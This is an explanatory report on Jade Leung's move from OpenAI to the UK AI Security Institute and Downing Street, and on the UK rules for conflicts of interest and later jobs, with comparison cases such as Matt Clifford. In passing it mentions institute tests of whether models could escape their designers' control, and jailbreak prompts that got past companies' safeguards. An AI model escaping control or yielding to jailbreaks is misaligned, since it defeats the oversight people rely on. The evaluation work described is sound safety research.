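# Jade Leung's move from OpenAI to the UK government, and the debate over conflicts of interest

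## Who is Jade Leung, and what did she do at OpenAI and in government?

Jade Leung is a New Zealand AI governance researcher. She led governance work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until October 2023, when she joined the British government's new team for testing advanced AI models. She later became the team's chief technology officer. In August 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser, and she held both posts until the end of September 2026.

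Leung's OpenAI connection made headlines in 2025, in Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025) and UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister*. Neither article criticises her. The interest lay in her move from OpenAI, a frontier lab (one of the few companies that develop the most capable AI models), to an institute that examines such companies' models, and then to a job advising the Prime Minister.

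A governance team at a frontier lab works on questions such as what the company should test before a release, what it should tell governments, and what rules it should support. In a November 2022 interview with Monk for the New Zealand outlet Stuff, *A CHAT WITH... DR JADE LEUNG*, Leung said her team's core mission was to work out how to reach very powerful AI systems safely, if anyone got that far. She wanted the work to proceed democratically and to benefit most of the population rather than a small minority.

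The government institute, AISI, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. It accurately describes itself as a state-backed research organisation. Its staff test models and study risks, but they do not license anything. According to the industry association techUK (2024), AISI is not a regulator, its tests do not certify a system as safe, and developers keep the decision to release. The institute sees models before launch because companies agreed to show them. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024), the institute's first chair, counted nine leading companies that accepted such testing around the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

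### From Auckland to OpenAI

Leung trained as a civil engineer at the University of Auckland and went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. In her doctorate, which she finished in 2019, she used the history of earlier strategic technologies to study who would govern AI. While at Oxford she helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's profile, *Jade Leung*, lists her as its former head of research and partnerships. According to UKTN, she held that job for almost three years before joining OpenAI in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser. By the time of the Stuff interview, she was 28, living in San Francisco, and had become governance lead.

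Leung's biography on the OECD website, *Jade Leung*, describes her as also being a partner at Apollo Projects during these years, at the same time as she advised OpenAI. In a call for applicants, Apollo Projects introduced itself as a venture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his siblings Max and Jack. It offered quick early funding for "moonshots", ideas that most investors find too risky or too technically difficult. The fund also took outside money. Mathews (2023) found in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* that the university's endowment had put $18.7 million into it.

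The OECD biography gives the firm's name but not its owners, so only the name links it to the Altmans. It is very probably their firm. If so, Leung worked for two organisations with the same man at or near the top. The biography gives no end date for the partnership, and a partner's title does not establish what she owned. No published register of Leung's interests has been found, but its absence is not evidence of a conflict.

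### What the government posts allowed

Leung's first government employer was the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Taskforce (2023) announced that it had recruited "a leading expert in safety protocols and governance of frontier AI systems" from OpenAI, in a report that Hogarth (2023) published on 30 October, days before the Bletchley summit. She had been on the staff for some months when she became chief technology officer. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, lists the appointment among the events since February. Press accounts often say instead that she joined in that role.

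The institute wanted to hire people from frontier labs. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department employed one AI researcher. He made the team's combined experience in frontier AI his main performance measure, and reported that it rose from 150 to 168 years between November and January. By May 2024, more than 30 technical researchers had joined. Perrigo wrote in a 2024 TIME profile that Leung took a big pay cut to make the move.

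According to Perrigo, her main task there was to recruit staff and to design and oversee evaluations. In an evaluation, researchers give a model tasks and measure how well it does them, or how much it would help someone with bad intentions. Leung's evaluations covered cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and a more speculative set tested whether a system could escape its designers' control. Hogarth's reports also describe work on AI's effects on individuals and society, and on the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models. In April 2024 the institute tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions, got past those safeguards. By the time of the TIME profile, it had also completed two tests under early-access arrangements, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

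The post carried influence because whoever designs the tests has a large say in which dangers the government measures, and therefore in what ministers hear about a company's product. The post did not carry the authority to stop a launch.

Leung's second post brought her much closer to political decisions. According to the government's notice of 15 August 2025, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, she would report directly to the Prime Minister and to the technology secretary, then Peter Kyle, and split her time between Downing Street and AISI. Ministers would still make the decisions, but few people in government can put a recommendation to a prime minister in person. She replaced the investor Matt Clifford, who publicly welcomed her experience "in frontier labs, VC and government". Her remit was broader than AISI's and included helping Britain "unlock the benefits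 and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI", with the work tied to economic growth.

From then on, Leung both oversaw the technical measurement of AI risk and advised on a policy that had growth among its aims. When the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Computer Weekly gave both her titles and quoted her calling the findings the most robust public evidence from any government on the speed of AI progress. She also stressed "the importance of independent evaluation".

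Her achievements as adviser are harder to establish. In a September 2026 farewell tribute, published in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited her with building AISI into a world-leading institution, securing an AI deal between the UK and Ukraine, and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government eases planning and power supply for data centres. The institute's own progress reports support the claim that she played a substantial part in building it, but the only evidence of her role in the Ukraine deal is Narayan's statement. The growth zones were already government policy in January 2025, seven months before she became adviser, so any credit must be for carrying the policy out.

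### What Leung has said about who should govern AI

Leung's fullest public argument about AI governance is an awkward one for someone who later became a government official. She made it in a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, while still at Oxford, and the organisers published the talk the following spring. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that states are poorly equipped to lead while rules for AI are still forming, that private labs are better placed to do so, and that labs have their own reasons to lead in the public's interest.

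She accepted the usual case for states, which is that only they have political legitimacy and the power to legislate, and that providing public goods is their job. But she argued that AI is a global problem while states are national, and that laws treat a technology as fixed even though it keeps changing. She also said that governments lack the in-house expertise to judge an uncertain technology, so they either restrict it early out of fear or act too late. Labs, in her view, already have that expertise and operate across borders.

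Leung's argument depends mostly on the third claim, which she based on companies' pursuit of profit rather than on good character. She argued that badly designed regulation costs companies money, so they have a financial reason to do early what a sensible regulator would later demand. Public anger also drives away customers and employees. Her best example came from biotechnology, where firms that make DNA to order began screening customers' requests for signs of malicious use. The practice became US policy a couple of years later.

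But Leung called private labs "insufficient" because they cannot pass laws and because outside groups are often better at checking whether companies keep their promises. She wanted companies to lead a regime that stayed publicly accountable. When a questioner objected that labs are not democratic institutions, Leung replied that one might trade away some democracy for speed and better-designed rules. She conceded that public pressure on companies sometimes fails, and said of the lack of recourse against a lab that goes wrong, "that's a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve."

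It was a serious gap, because an argument for company leadership that depends on outside pressure needs an account of what happens when that pressure fails.

By 2022, when she was at OpenAI, Leung was talking more about the dangers of AI. She told Monk that she saw no particular reason why people could not build systems that rival human intelligence, and called that "pretty scary territory". She expected AI to automate knowledge work before physical work, worried about its use in weapons, and wanted developers to be as cautious as they could. She said little in the interview about who should enforce that caution.

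Two papers from 2023, which Leung co-wrote during her last year at OpenAI, are more definite. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends that companies assess risks before releasing a model, let outsiders examine how it behaves, use the results when deciding on release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. It also recommends that governments set up a process for writing safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. It treats self-regulation as a first step that government action must follow. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* recommends that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them, use the results in decisions about training, release and security, and keep policymakers informed. The work Leung took up at AISI a few months later was close to what this paper describes. She put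 her name to both papers, but they have many authors and may differ from what she would have written alone.

Leung later explained her move in an interview with TIME. For decisions about how to govern AI, she said, "You really want a public interest body that is genuinely representing people". She added that such decisions, by definition, have to happen outside the organisations that develop the models.

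Leung's view did change, at least on what matters most. In 2018 she was prepared to give up some democratic control to get expertise and speed, but by 2024 she put democratic control first. The shift is smaller than the two titles suggest, because the talk was about who should move first, while the interview was about who should decide, and she had never thought companies were sufficient. Circumstances had also changed, since a main complaint in 2018 was that governments did not understand the technology, and AISI was an attempt to fix that. The TIME profile does not mention the talk, so it is unclear whether Leung would explain the change this way.

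The dates of Leung's positions don't fit well with the idea that she took the views of whoever was paying her. She argued for company leadership as an academic, before she worked for OpenAI, and put her name to a paper arguing for binding regulation while she was on its staff. But OpenAI's leaders were themselves calling for licences in 2023, so the paper didn't require much independence from her employer. The record is too thin to settle whether her employers shaped her positions.

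### Since September 2026

The government reorganised the bodies around Leung's posts before she left them. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, abolished AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). He also set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, unrelated to the 2023 body of similar name. Lord Vallance chairs it (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026), and Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, runs it (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). It is unclear where AISI now sits in government. At the end of November, the AISI web page carrying its two directors' letter to Burnham still placed the institute in the abolished department (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime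 Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would step back from both full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, and the government expects her to keep giving strategic advice on AI safety and security. She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. She has left the Prime Minister's office but still has roles in government, and none of her three new positions is at an AI company.

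The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course". A month later, Burnham was still looking for one, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. The new adviser would cover frontier AI and its use in public services, and prepare for AI's effect on jobs, especially for new graduates. No successor appears to have been named by early December.

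## What conflicts can such a move create, and what do the UK's rules require?

Someone who moves from a frontier lab into government can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. Under the UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, a conflict exists when a secondary interest could distort someone's judgement in an official role, even if the person never gains from it. It also counts as a conflict if a reasonable person could think there was one.

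### Shares, loyalties, secrets and future jobs

The most obvious conflict is financial. An official who tests AI models while owning shares or options in a company that makes them could lose money by writing a harsh report. Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, held investments in Anthropic and three other companies within the institute's field when he took the job. Selling or giving up a holding (divestment) removes this conflict, while stepping out of a decision (recusal) removes it only for that decision. Recusal is a weak substitute at AISI because so few companies build the models it tests. An evaluator who stepped out of everything affecting one of them would be unable to do a large part of the job, and a finding about a rival could still change the value of the shares.

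Loyalty is harder to deal with. An official who once ran a lab's safety team might have to judge safeguards that former colleagues designed, and might trust them too readily. Recusal can keep the official out of that judgement. But people also pick up assumptions at work about which risks are serious and how much testing a company can bear, and they apply those assumptions to every company. Selling shares doesn't remove these assumptions, and an official can't step out of every decision they affect.

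Confidential information can travel in both directions. A recruit from a lab may know its unreleased plans, and an official leaving AISI for a lab may know how a competitor's unreleased model did in tests. Recusal can stop someone from learning more, but neither recusal nor divestment removes what they already know. A duty of confidence and the passing of time do help. Michelle Donelan, a former technology secretary, wanted to advise the firm Fullbrook Strategies. The UK government's *Advice letter* to her gives her old department's view that most of what she knew, including about frontier models, had gone out of date after nine months. The department was more worried about her knowledge of the government's approach to online misinformation.

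Finally, an official may hope for a job in the industry and go easy on companies that might offer one. In February 2025 Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), left for a job in Anthropic's external affairs team. Nothing in the published decision suggests the prospect affected her work, and the department took her off live policy discussions before she left. Recusal works in a case like hers, where the official has a particular employer in mind. It can do little about a general hope of working in AI one day, and divestment can do nothing about it.

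### Who has to declare what

People must declare much the same interests whatever their type of post, including shares, outside work and family ties that could be relevant to the role. For civil servants, the list also includes previous jobs, especially in their first years in government. Who handles the declaration and how much of it the public sees depend much more on the type of post.

Civil servants are employees who must be politically impartial. Special advisers are ministers' political appointees and count as temporary civil servants. Direct ministerial appointees are people a minister picks for advisory posts, usually unpaid and for less than 18 months. They are not civil servants and cannot exercise executive authority. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026) sets out the rules for special advisers, and the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial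 Appointments* (2026) sets out those for direct ministerial appointees.

| Type of post | Who receives the declaration | Who decides what to do about a conflict | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | Usually the line manager, before any job offer | The line manager, with harder cases going up to the permanent secretary, the department's top official | Relevant interests of officials on the department's board, and paid outside jobs of senior civil servants |
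| Special adviser | The permanent secretary | The permanent secretary considers the declaration | Interests relevant to the role, once a year |
| Direct ministerial appointee | The department, before the appointment | The minister, after an assessment by the permanent secretary | Terms of reference, and interests where the department publishes them |

A civil servant's manager must remove any actual conflict, for example by changing the person's duties or requiring recusal or divestment. A potential or perceived conflict can remain if the department has safeguards in place. Senior civil servants must confirm every year that their declarations are up to date. This arrangement relies on officials to be open and on managers to be strict with people they may have been keen to hire. The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) describes a more demanding system, with a central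 online register and a yearly declaration from all staff.

If a direct appointee's post is high-profile or unusually close to ministers' decisions, a senior official must interview the candidate about conflicts before the appointment. The government first published such guidance on 30 October 2025, according to *Ministers*, a written answer to Parliament from the Cabinet Office minister (Thomas-Symonds, 2025). Before that, departments worked from an internal note. When another questioner asked the minister to ensure that direct appointees' interests appear on the government's website, he replied that departments were responsible for publishing details of the appointments they make (Thomas-Symonds, 2025, *Public Appointments*). DSIT (2024) did set up public registers for its own appointees.

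### The rules on leaving

The Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs that people take after leaving government. The version for officials, the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, treats movement between government and other sectors as good for the public, but is also meant to stop officials from favouring a future employer or taking contacts and secrets to a new one.

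The rules are stricter for more senior grades. Directors general and permanent secretaries must apply before taking any new job in the two years after they leave, and can expect a ban on lobbying the government for those two years. Permanent secretaries normally have to wait at least three months before starting. Directors and deputy directors are also covered for two years, but need to apply only if the new job is linked to their old one. An official has such a link if they made policy affecting the employer, had official dealings with it, or saw its competitors' commercially sensitive information. More junior staff face the same test, normally for one year.

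The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament that the Civil Service Commission would now advise on the most senior officials and special advisers, and that Sir Laurie Magnus, the Prime Minister's adviser on ministerial standards, would advise on former ministers. Ministers who seriously break the rules may now have to repay their severance money.

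The new bodies still only advise. The Prime Minister makes the final decision on the most senior officials, and the permanent secretary does so for special advisers. The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) acknowledges that departments handle the vast majority of cases themselves. The Commission will now audit those decisions, which may be the more useful part of the reform. ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, thought the changes did not go far enough. According to Markson's *The end of Acoba* (2025), she believed the rules needed to be simpler and stronger, and that departments had to show more commitment to them.

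The conditions vary a good deal between cases. DSIT told McGregor not to engage with the government for three months after leaving. For a year she could not lobby for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, but she could work on the agreement the government had recently signed with the company. James Lowe, the government's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. His published conditions include no waiting period and no lobbying ban. Until he left, he had to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve Anthropic, and afterwards he could not use privileged information.

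The difference makes sense if lobbying is the main danger, since engineers are less likely to lobby. But a lab mostly gains knowledge from a technical recruit, and outsiders can't easily check whether the recruit is using what they learned in government.

The Commission has been stricter with a more senior official. Michael Potter, the former government chief digital officer, wanted a part-time advisory role at UKAI, a trade body for AI companies. The Civil Service Commission's *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026) bars him from lobbying, advising on government contracts or starting contact with the government for UKAI until two years after he left government. He also may not advise on policies he had a material role in developing. The Commission thought the risk from his inside information was limited, partly because he had left more than 14 months earlier.

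### Ian Hogarth's agreement

Hogarth's case is the fullest public example of how AISI's parent department handled one person's conflicts. He was an investor in AI companies when the government appointed him, and he remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what he and the permanent secretary agreed when he started in June 2023.

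Four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He divested the first three. He also gave up his holding in the AI firm Faculty, although the department considered it out of scope. For Stability AI, he instead made arrangements to receive no personal financial gain from his shareholding. The published summary doesn't explain how those arrangements work.

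The sale price of each holding was its value when Hogarth became chair, regardless of its value at the time of the sale. Suppose a chair owns 1,000 shares in a lab, worth £10 each on the day of the appointment, and the price rises to £25 by the time a buyer is ready. An ordinary sale would bring in £25,000, but under the fixed price the chair gets £10,000 and the buyer gains the other £15,000. Because nothing the chair does in office can raise the payment, the chair has no financial reason to favour the company while the sale is pending.

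That is a strong remedy for a financial conflict, especially when it involves shares in a private company, which can take a long time to sell. It depends on a fair valuation at the start, which is harder to get without a public market price. It also does not change friendships or shared assumptions.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass non-public information from his government role to outside interests. At Plural, he agreed to stay out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. He could keep other investments that the department judged irrelevant to the institute. The register does not list all of them, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. DSIT added his declaration to its online registers in October 2024, sixteen months after he took the post.

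### Which rules applied to Leung

No public document found so far gives the formal category of Leung's two full-time posts, but the evidence suggests she was a civil servant in both. She was on the staff of AISI, which was part of a government department. As the Prime Minister's AI adviser, she is not on the Cabinet Office's list of every special adviser in post on 31 March 2026. She is also not on the list of DSIT's direct appointees that technology minister Ian Murray gave Parliament in December 2025. That list, in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), includes Hogarth and Leung's predecessor, Clifford.

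There is also a precedent in Henry de Zoete's post as AI adviser to Rishi Sunak, which was a civil service position, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. But Murray's list covers only one department, and it shows Clifford's appointment as current months after he had left. No equivalent list for the Cabinet Office has been found, so a direct appointment there remains possible.

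If Leung was a civil servant, she had to declare her time at OpenAI and any relevant shares before she joined, and to update the declaration when she became an adviser. Her manager would have had to remove any actual conflict. But unless she sat on the departmental board, none of this would normally have become public. Clifford's interests and the safeguards he agreed to became public because he was a direct appointee, as the minister Feryal Clark confirmed in *Matt Clifford* (Clark, 2025). The public could therefore learn more about the interests of an unpaid, part-time adviser than about those of the full-time official who replaced him. The likely reason is the type of appointment, which is not evidence about either person's conduct.

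Searches of the web, news coverage, freedom-of-information releases and parliamentary questions found no published declaration or recusal by Leung, and no statement about whether she ever held OpenAI equity or what happened to it if she did. DSIT's registers for direct appointees have no entry for her. A separate register of senior civil servants' paid outside jobs from April 2023 to March 2024 (DSIT, 2024) lists only one person, who is not Leung. That register excludes shares, unpaid roles and anyone below the Senior Civil Service, which may include her, so it can't establish when her partnership at Apollo Projects ended. The lack of published information is not evidence that she did anything wrong.

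### Her new posts and the Hoover fellowship

It is less clear which rules have applied to Leung since the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office did not give her category of appointment, pay or arrangements for conflicts when it announced her new posts at AISI and the AI Taskforce. Hogarth chaired AISI as a direct appointee, so Leung, as vice-chair, may well be one too. In that case she would have to make a formal declaration, and the permanent secretary would have to assess the risks, including any from her fellowship at the Hoover Institution. The government should also publish her terms of reference.

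If the new posts took her out of the civil service, the Business Appointment Rules would also cover the fellowship. Whether she needed permission would depend on her old grade and, if she was below director general, on whether her work had any of the listed links with Hoover. The Cabinet Office's guidance on applying the rules treats academic research as lower-risk work and offers a shorter application form for it. If she is still a part-time civil servant, she must declare the fellowship as an outside job, and her manager would have to approve it if it could affect her official work. The most recent exit decisions from DSIT (2026) stop in March, too early to include hers.

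In either case, the main task is managing confidential information. A research fellow who also advises the government on AI security must keep unannounced policy and companies' confidential test results out of her research.

The rules would matter more if an AISI official wanted to go back to a frontier lab. Someone who had seen rival companies' confidential information would have to apply under them. The Cabinet Office expects leavers not to work in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility, but AISI is not a regulator, so that expectation may not apply to its staff. Departments can also count a return to a former career in the applicant's favour, because the applicant already had experience in the field. That is fair to people who leave a career to serve in government, but it means someone who came from a lab may find it easier to join one afterwards than a career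 official would, even if both have seen the same confidential information.

### Criticism of the appointments

The same searches found no published criticism of Leung over conflicts of interest, and no reply from her. Critics have instead criticized the system and other people. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to object to Clifford's plan to keep chairing a public research funder while working for Anthropic. She asked whether the government would ever find a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, and did not mention Leung.

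Campaigners have raised doubts about recusal more generally. Transparency International UK's *Late recusals* argues that recusal failed to deal with conflicts in the appointment of England's football regulator. The group backs the National Audit Office's proposal for a central electronic register of conflicts, and notes that another group, Spotlight on Corruption, wants any such register to be public. People could then see whether the government had identified a conflict over OpenAI in Leung's case, instead of guessing from her job title.

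## What happened when others moved between AI companies and government?

Matt Clifford, who advised the Prime Minister on AI before Leung, is the best-documented case of someone moving between the AI industry and the British government. He was an investor when he became an adviser, and he later took a job at Anthropic. Useful comparisons include two people who left Downing Street for Anthropic and two who moved from the industry into the US government.

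| Person | Move | Interest at stake | Main safeguard | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford, 2025 | Investor to Downing Street adviser | Stakes in hundreds of technology firms | Frozen investments, recusal, sale of one stake | No known breach, but the public register left out most of the holdings |
| Matt Clifford, 2026 | Chair of a public research funder to Anthropic, at first keeping both roles | His new employer's interests and confidential information | Recusal | He resigned as chair within a week of the announcement |
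| Rishi Sunak and Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street to Anthropic | Contacts and inside knowledge | Two-year limits on lobbying | No known breach, and the limits ended in mid-2026 |
| David Sacks | Investor to White House adviser | Hundreds of investments with ties to AI | Partial divestment and ethics waivers | The waivers allowed the remaining conflict |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then a non-profit, to the US AI Safety Institute | Past ties and beliefs | Gave up a role at Anthropic | Staff reportedly objected, but he got the job |

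### Clifford as adviser and investor

Clifford co-founded the venture capital firm Entrepreneur First. In the summer of 2024 he led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Starmer accepted all 50 of its recommendations in January 2025 and made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities.

*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) sets out the terms of that post. The terms covered his interests in any company that did much of its business in AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, computing infrastructure or digital skills. While he was adviser, he could not invest more in such companies, take part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in them, or change the size of his holdings without the permanent secretary's written agreement. He also had to stay out of all public procurement decisions and any discussion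 of a matter in which he had a financial interest.

Clifford also agreed to try to sell his shares in the AI company Faculty within six months, for no more than they were worth when he signed. Hogarth had accepted a similar price limit. By February 2025 the register listed the stake as fully divested. For ten weeks after his post ended, Clifford could not take part in investment decisions or give Entrepreneur First investment advice.

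Apart from the Faculty sale, these terms froze Clifford's investments but let him keep them. Recusal works well when a decision concerns one company, but Clifford could hardly recuse himself from advising on the growth of a whole sector, which was his job. The register lists conditions only for the adviser's post, not for the 2024 review, which probably had more effect on policy.

Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* reported that Clifford had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, the month before he began the review. The public register did not mention the role. The department first told the newsletter that he had left the fund, whose website still listed him. Hakluyt Capital then said that he had stepped down the previous week, when the newsletter started asking questions.

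The register had also left out a stake of about 12 per cent in the health technology firm Accurx, which Entrepreneur First held for Clifford and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million in four years from selling software to the NHS. Clifford said he had never worked on health policy related to its business. He also said that the Hakluyt role was unpaid, and that he had not attended any board meetings or advised on any AI company.

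The department replied that he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full" and that the permanent secretary had agreed safeguards. Democracy for Sale understood that he had told officials about Hakluyt and the interests he held through Entrepreneur First, and that officials withheld the firm's investments as commercially sensitive. If so, the omissions were mostly the department's fault. Commercial sensitivity is a weak reason for withholding the Accurx stake, which anyone could find in company filings.

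The full list came out later in 2025 under freedom of information law. It covered nearly 500 technology firms, including 449 in which Entrepreneur First held stakes, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. At least eight of the firm's portfolio companies were involved in the Startup Coalition, an industry group that had lobbied for the government's plan to exempt AI developers from copyright law. Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board. George Havenhand of Spotlight on Corruption said that withholding hundreds of declared interests raised serious questions about whether the department was managing the conflicts robustly. Neither the department nor Clifford had replied when the article appeared.

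The figure of 500 companies may overstate Clifford's financial interest, because he owned only part of Entrepreneur First and the count doesn't show how much money he stood to make from any of them. But the public could not judge the safeguards without knowing which conflicts they were meant to address.

An investor with a portfolio this wide benefits when the government helps AI companies, whichever of them succeeds. Leung came from a single lab, OpenAI, and it isn't publicly known whether she kept shares in it. If she did, her financial interest would have been in one company and perhaps against its rivals. If she didn't, only loyalties and habits of thought would have remained, and the terms Clifford signed would have done little about those.

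### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford stopped advising Starmer in 2025 but continued to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. They assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards with him in August, with the approval of the department's interim permanent secretary. The science minister gave this account in a letter to Parliament but did not say when Clifford's talks with the company began (McDonald, 2026).

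The job became public on 2 September. Clifford would be Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, and he planned to remain ARIA's chair. According to The Stack, he told followers online that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took people's wish for control over the technology seriously.

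ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence like those it held with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in the commercial discussions and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled them behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps information from someone with a conflict, and used outside lawyers. Anthropic also said that those executives, not the chair, made decisions on procurement and on spending within programmes, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

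That is a reasonable answer to the worry that Clifford would steer ARIA's money to his employer, but a weaker answer to the worry about what he could learn as chair. Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) that ARIA's chair could see confidential details of British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year. A chair could learn which young companies have promising technology and are short of money without seeing any Anthropic contracts.

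On 4 September Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister on behalf of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She called the plan "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment officials had made and how they would protect commercially valuable information. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that the business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

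The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced Clifford out, but he told Darling that no one had asked him to resign. Both accounts may be accurate. Only days earlier, he had intended to stay, so the criticism very probably changed his mind, even if nobody ordered him to go. The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

The chair of a second committee, Liam Byrne of the Business and Trade Committee, then asked Reynolds in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look to the public and whether it would publish its assessments. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation. He asked for an answer by 11 September, but searches found no published reply.

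McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. By his summary, the August safeguards included recusal from decisions that could be seen to benefit Anthropic, and measures to stop Clifford's inside information from giving the company an advantage. The terms for the two-month handover were tighter:

- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
- Clifford's recusal now extended to decisions about the wider AI sector if Anthropic stood to gain disproportionately.
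- He had to keep sensitive government information confidential, and ARIA had to take care over what it shared.
- He could not use the chair's position to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- He had to consider whether the company's public positions clashed with his duties, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these safeguards, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board.

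The ban on partnerships is the strongest of these terms, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Much of the rest relied on Clifford to notice a problem. The word "disproportionately" also leaves room for argument. If ARIA had considered giving researchers money to spend on whichever frontier model they liked, Clifford could have argued that he was free to take part, because OpenAI and Google would have stood to gain as well as Anthropic.

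Oddly, the department demanded more for a two-month handover than it had for an arrangement with no announced end date. The obvious explanation is that the August terms were too weak, although McDonald expressed confidence in the later terms and did not criticise the earlier ones. He asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. He did not publish the assessment or answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal.

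Searches found nothing on what happened after 6 November: no confirmation that Clifford left on time, no name of a successor, and none of the fortnightly reports. The safeguards may have worked in practice, but they failed to persuade Parliament, and safeguards against a perceived conflict are partly meant to do that.

The Business Appointment Rules probably did not apply to Clifford. They cover former ministers and Crown servants such as civil servants and special advisers, but he had been a direct ministerial appointee and then the chair of a public body. McDonald's letter does not mention the rules and relies instead on the code of conduct for board members. The ten-week limits on Clifford as an adviser dealt with investments and had run out in 2025. He still had a duty of confidentiality, but no published condition stops him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, and his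 job covers a region that includes Britain.

This gap is serious because McGregor, a deputy director, faced published limits on lobbying when she joined the same company, while the man who wrote the national AI plan had no comparable limit that the public can see. In openDemocracy, Darling calls for a legally required cooling-off period for anyone who moves from policymaking to the companies affected. Such a law would have to apply to people based on the work they did, whatever type of post they held. But some unpaid, part-time advisers would refuse to serve if it restricted their careers afterwards.

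Leung was probably a civil servant, in which case she would face stricter rules than Clifford did if she wanted a job at a frontier lab.

### Rishi Sunak and Liam Booth-Smith

Two of Clifford's new colleagues had already moved from Downing Street to Anthropic, under published limits. Liam Booth-Smith was Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak was Prime Minister. He applied for an advertised job in Anthropic's external affairs team and received official clearance in May 2025, more than eleven months after leaving government. Sunak became a part-time senior adviser to the company that autumn and said he would give his pay to charity.

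Neither Sunak nor Booth-Smith was known to have made a decision in office about Anthropic in particular. In May 2023, Sunak spoke to the heads of several AI companies at a meeting that Booth-Smith attended as an observer. The larger concern was that, after leaving office, they could offer Anthropic contacts and knowledge of government thinking. Sunak had also set up AISI and driven the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's published advice on his appointment, 14 months and a change of government had made much of his information out of date, but not necessarily all of it.

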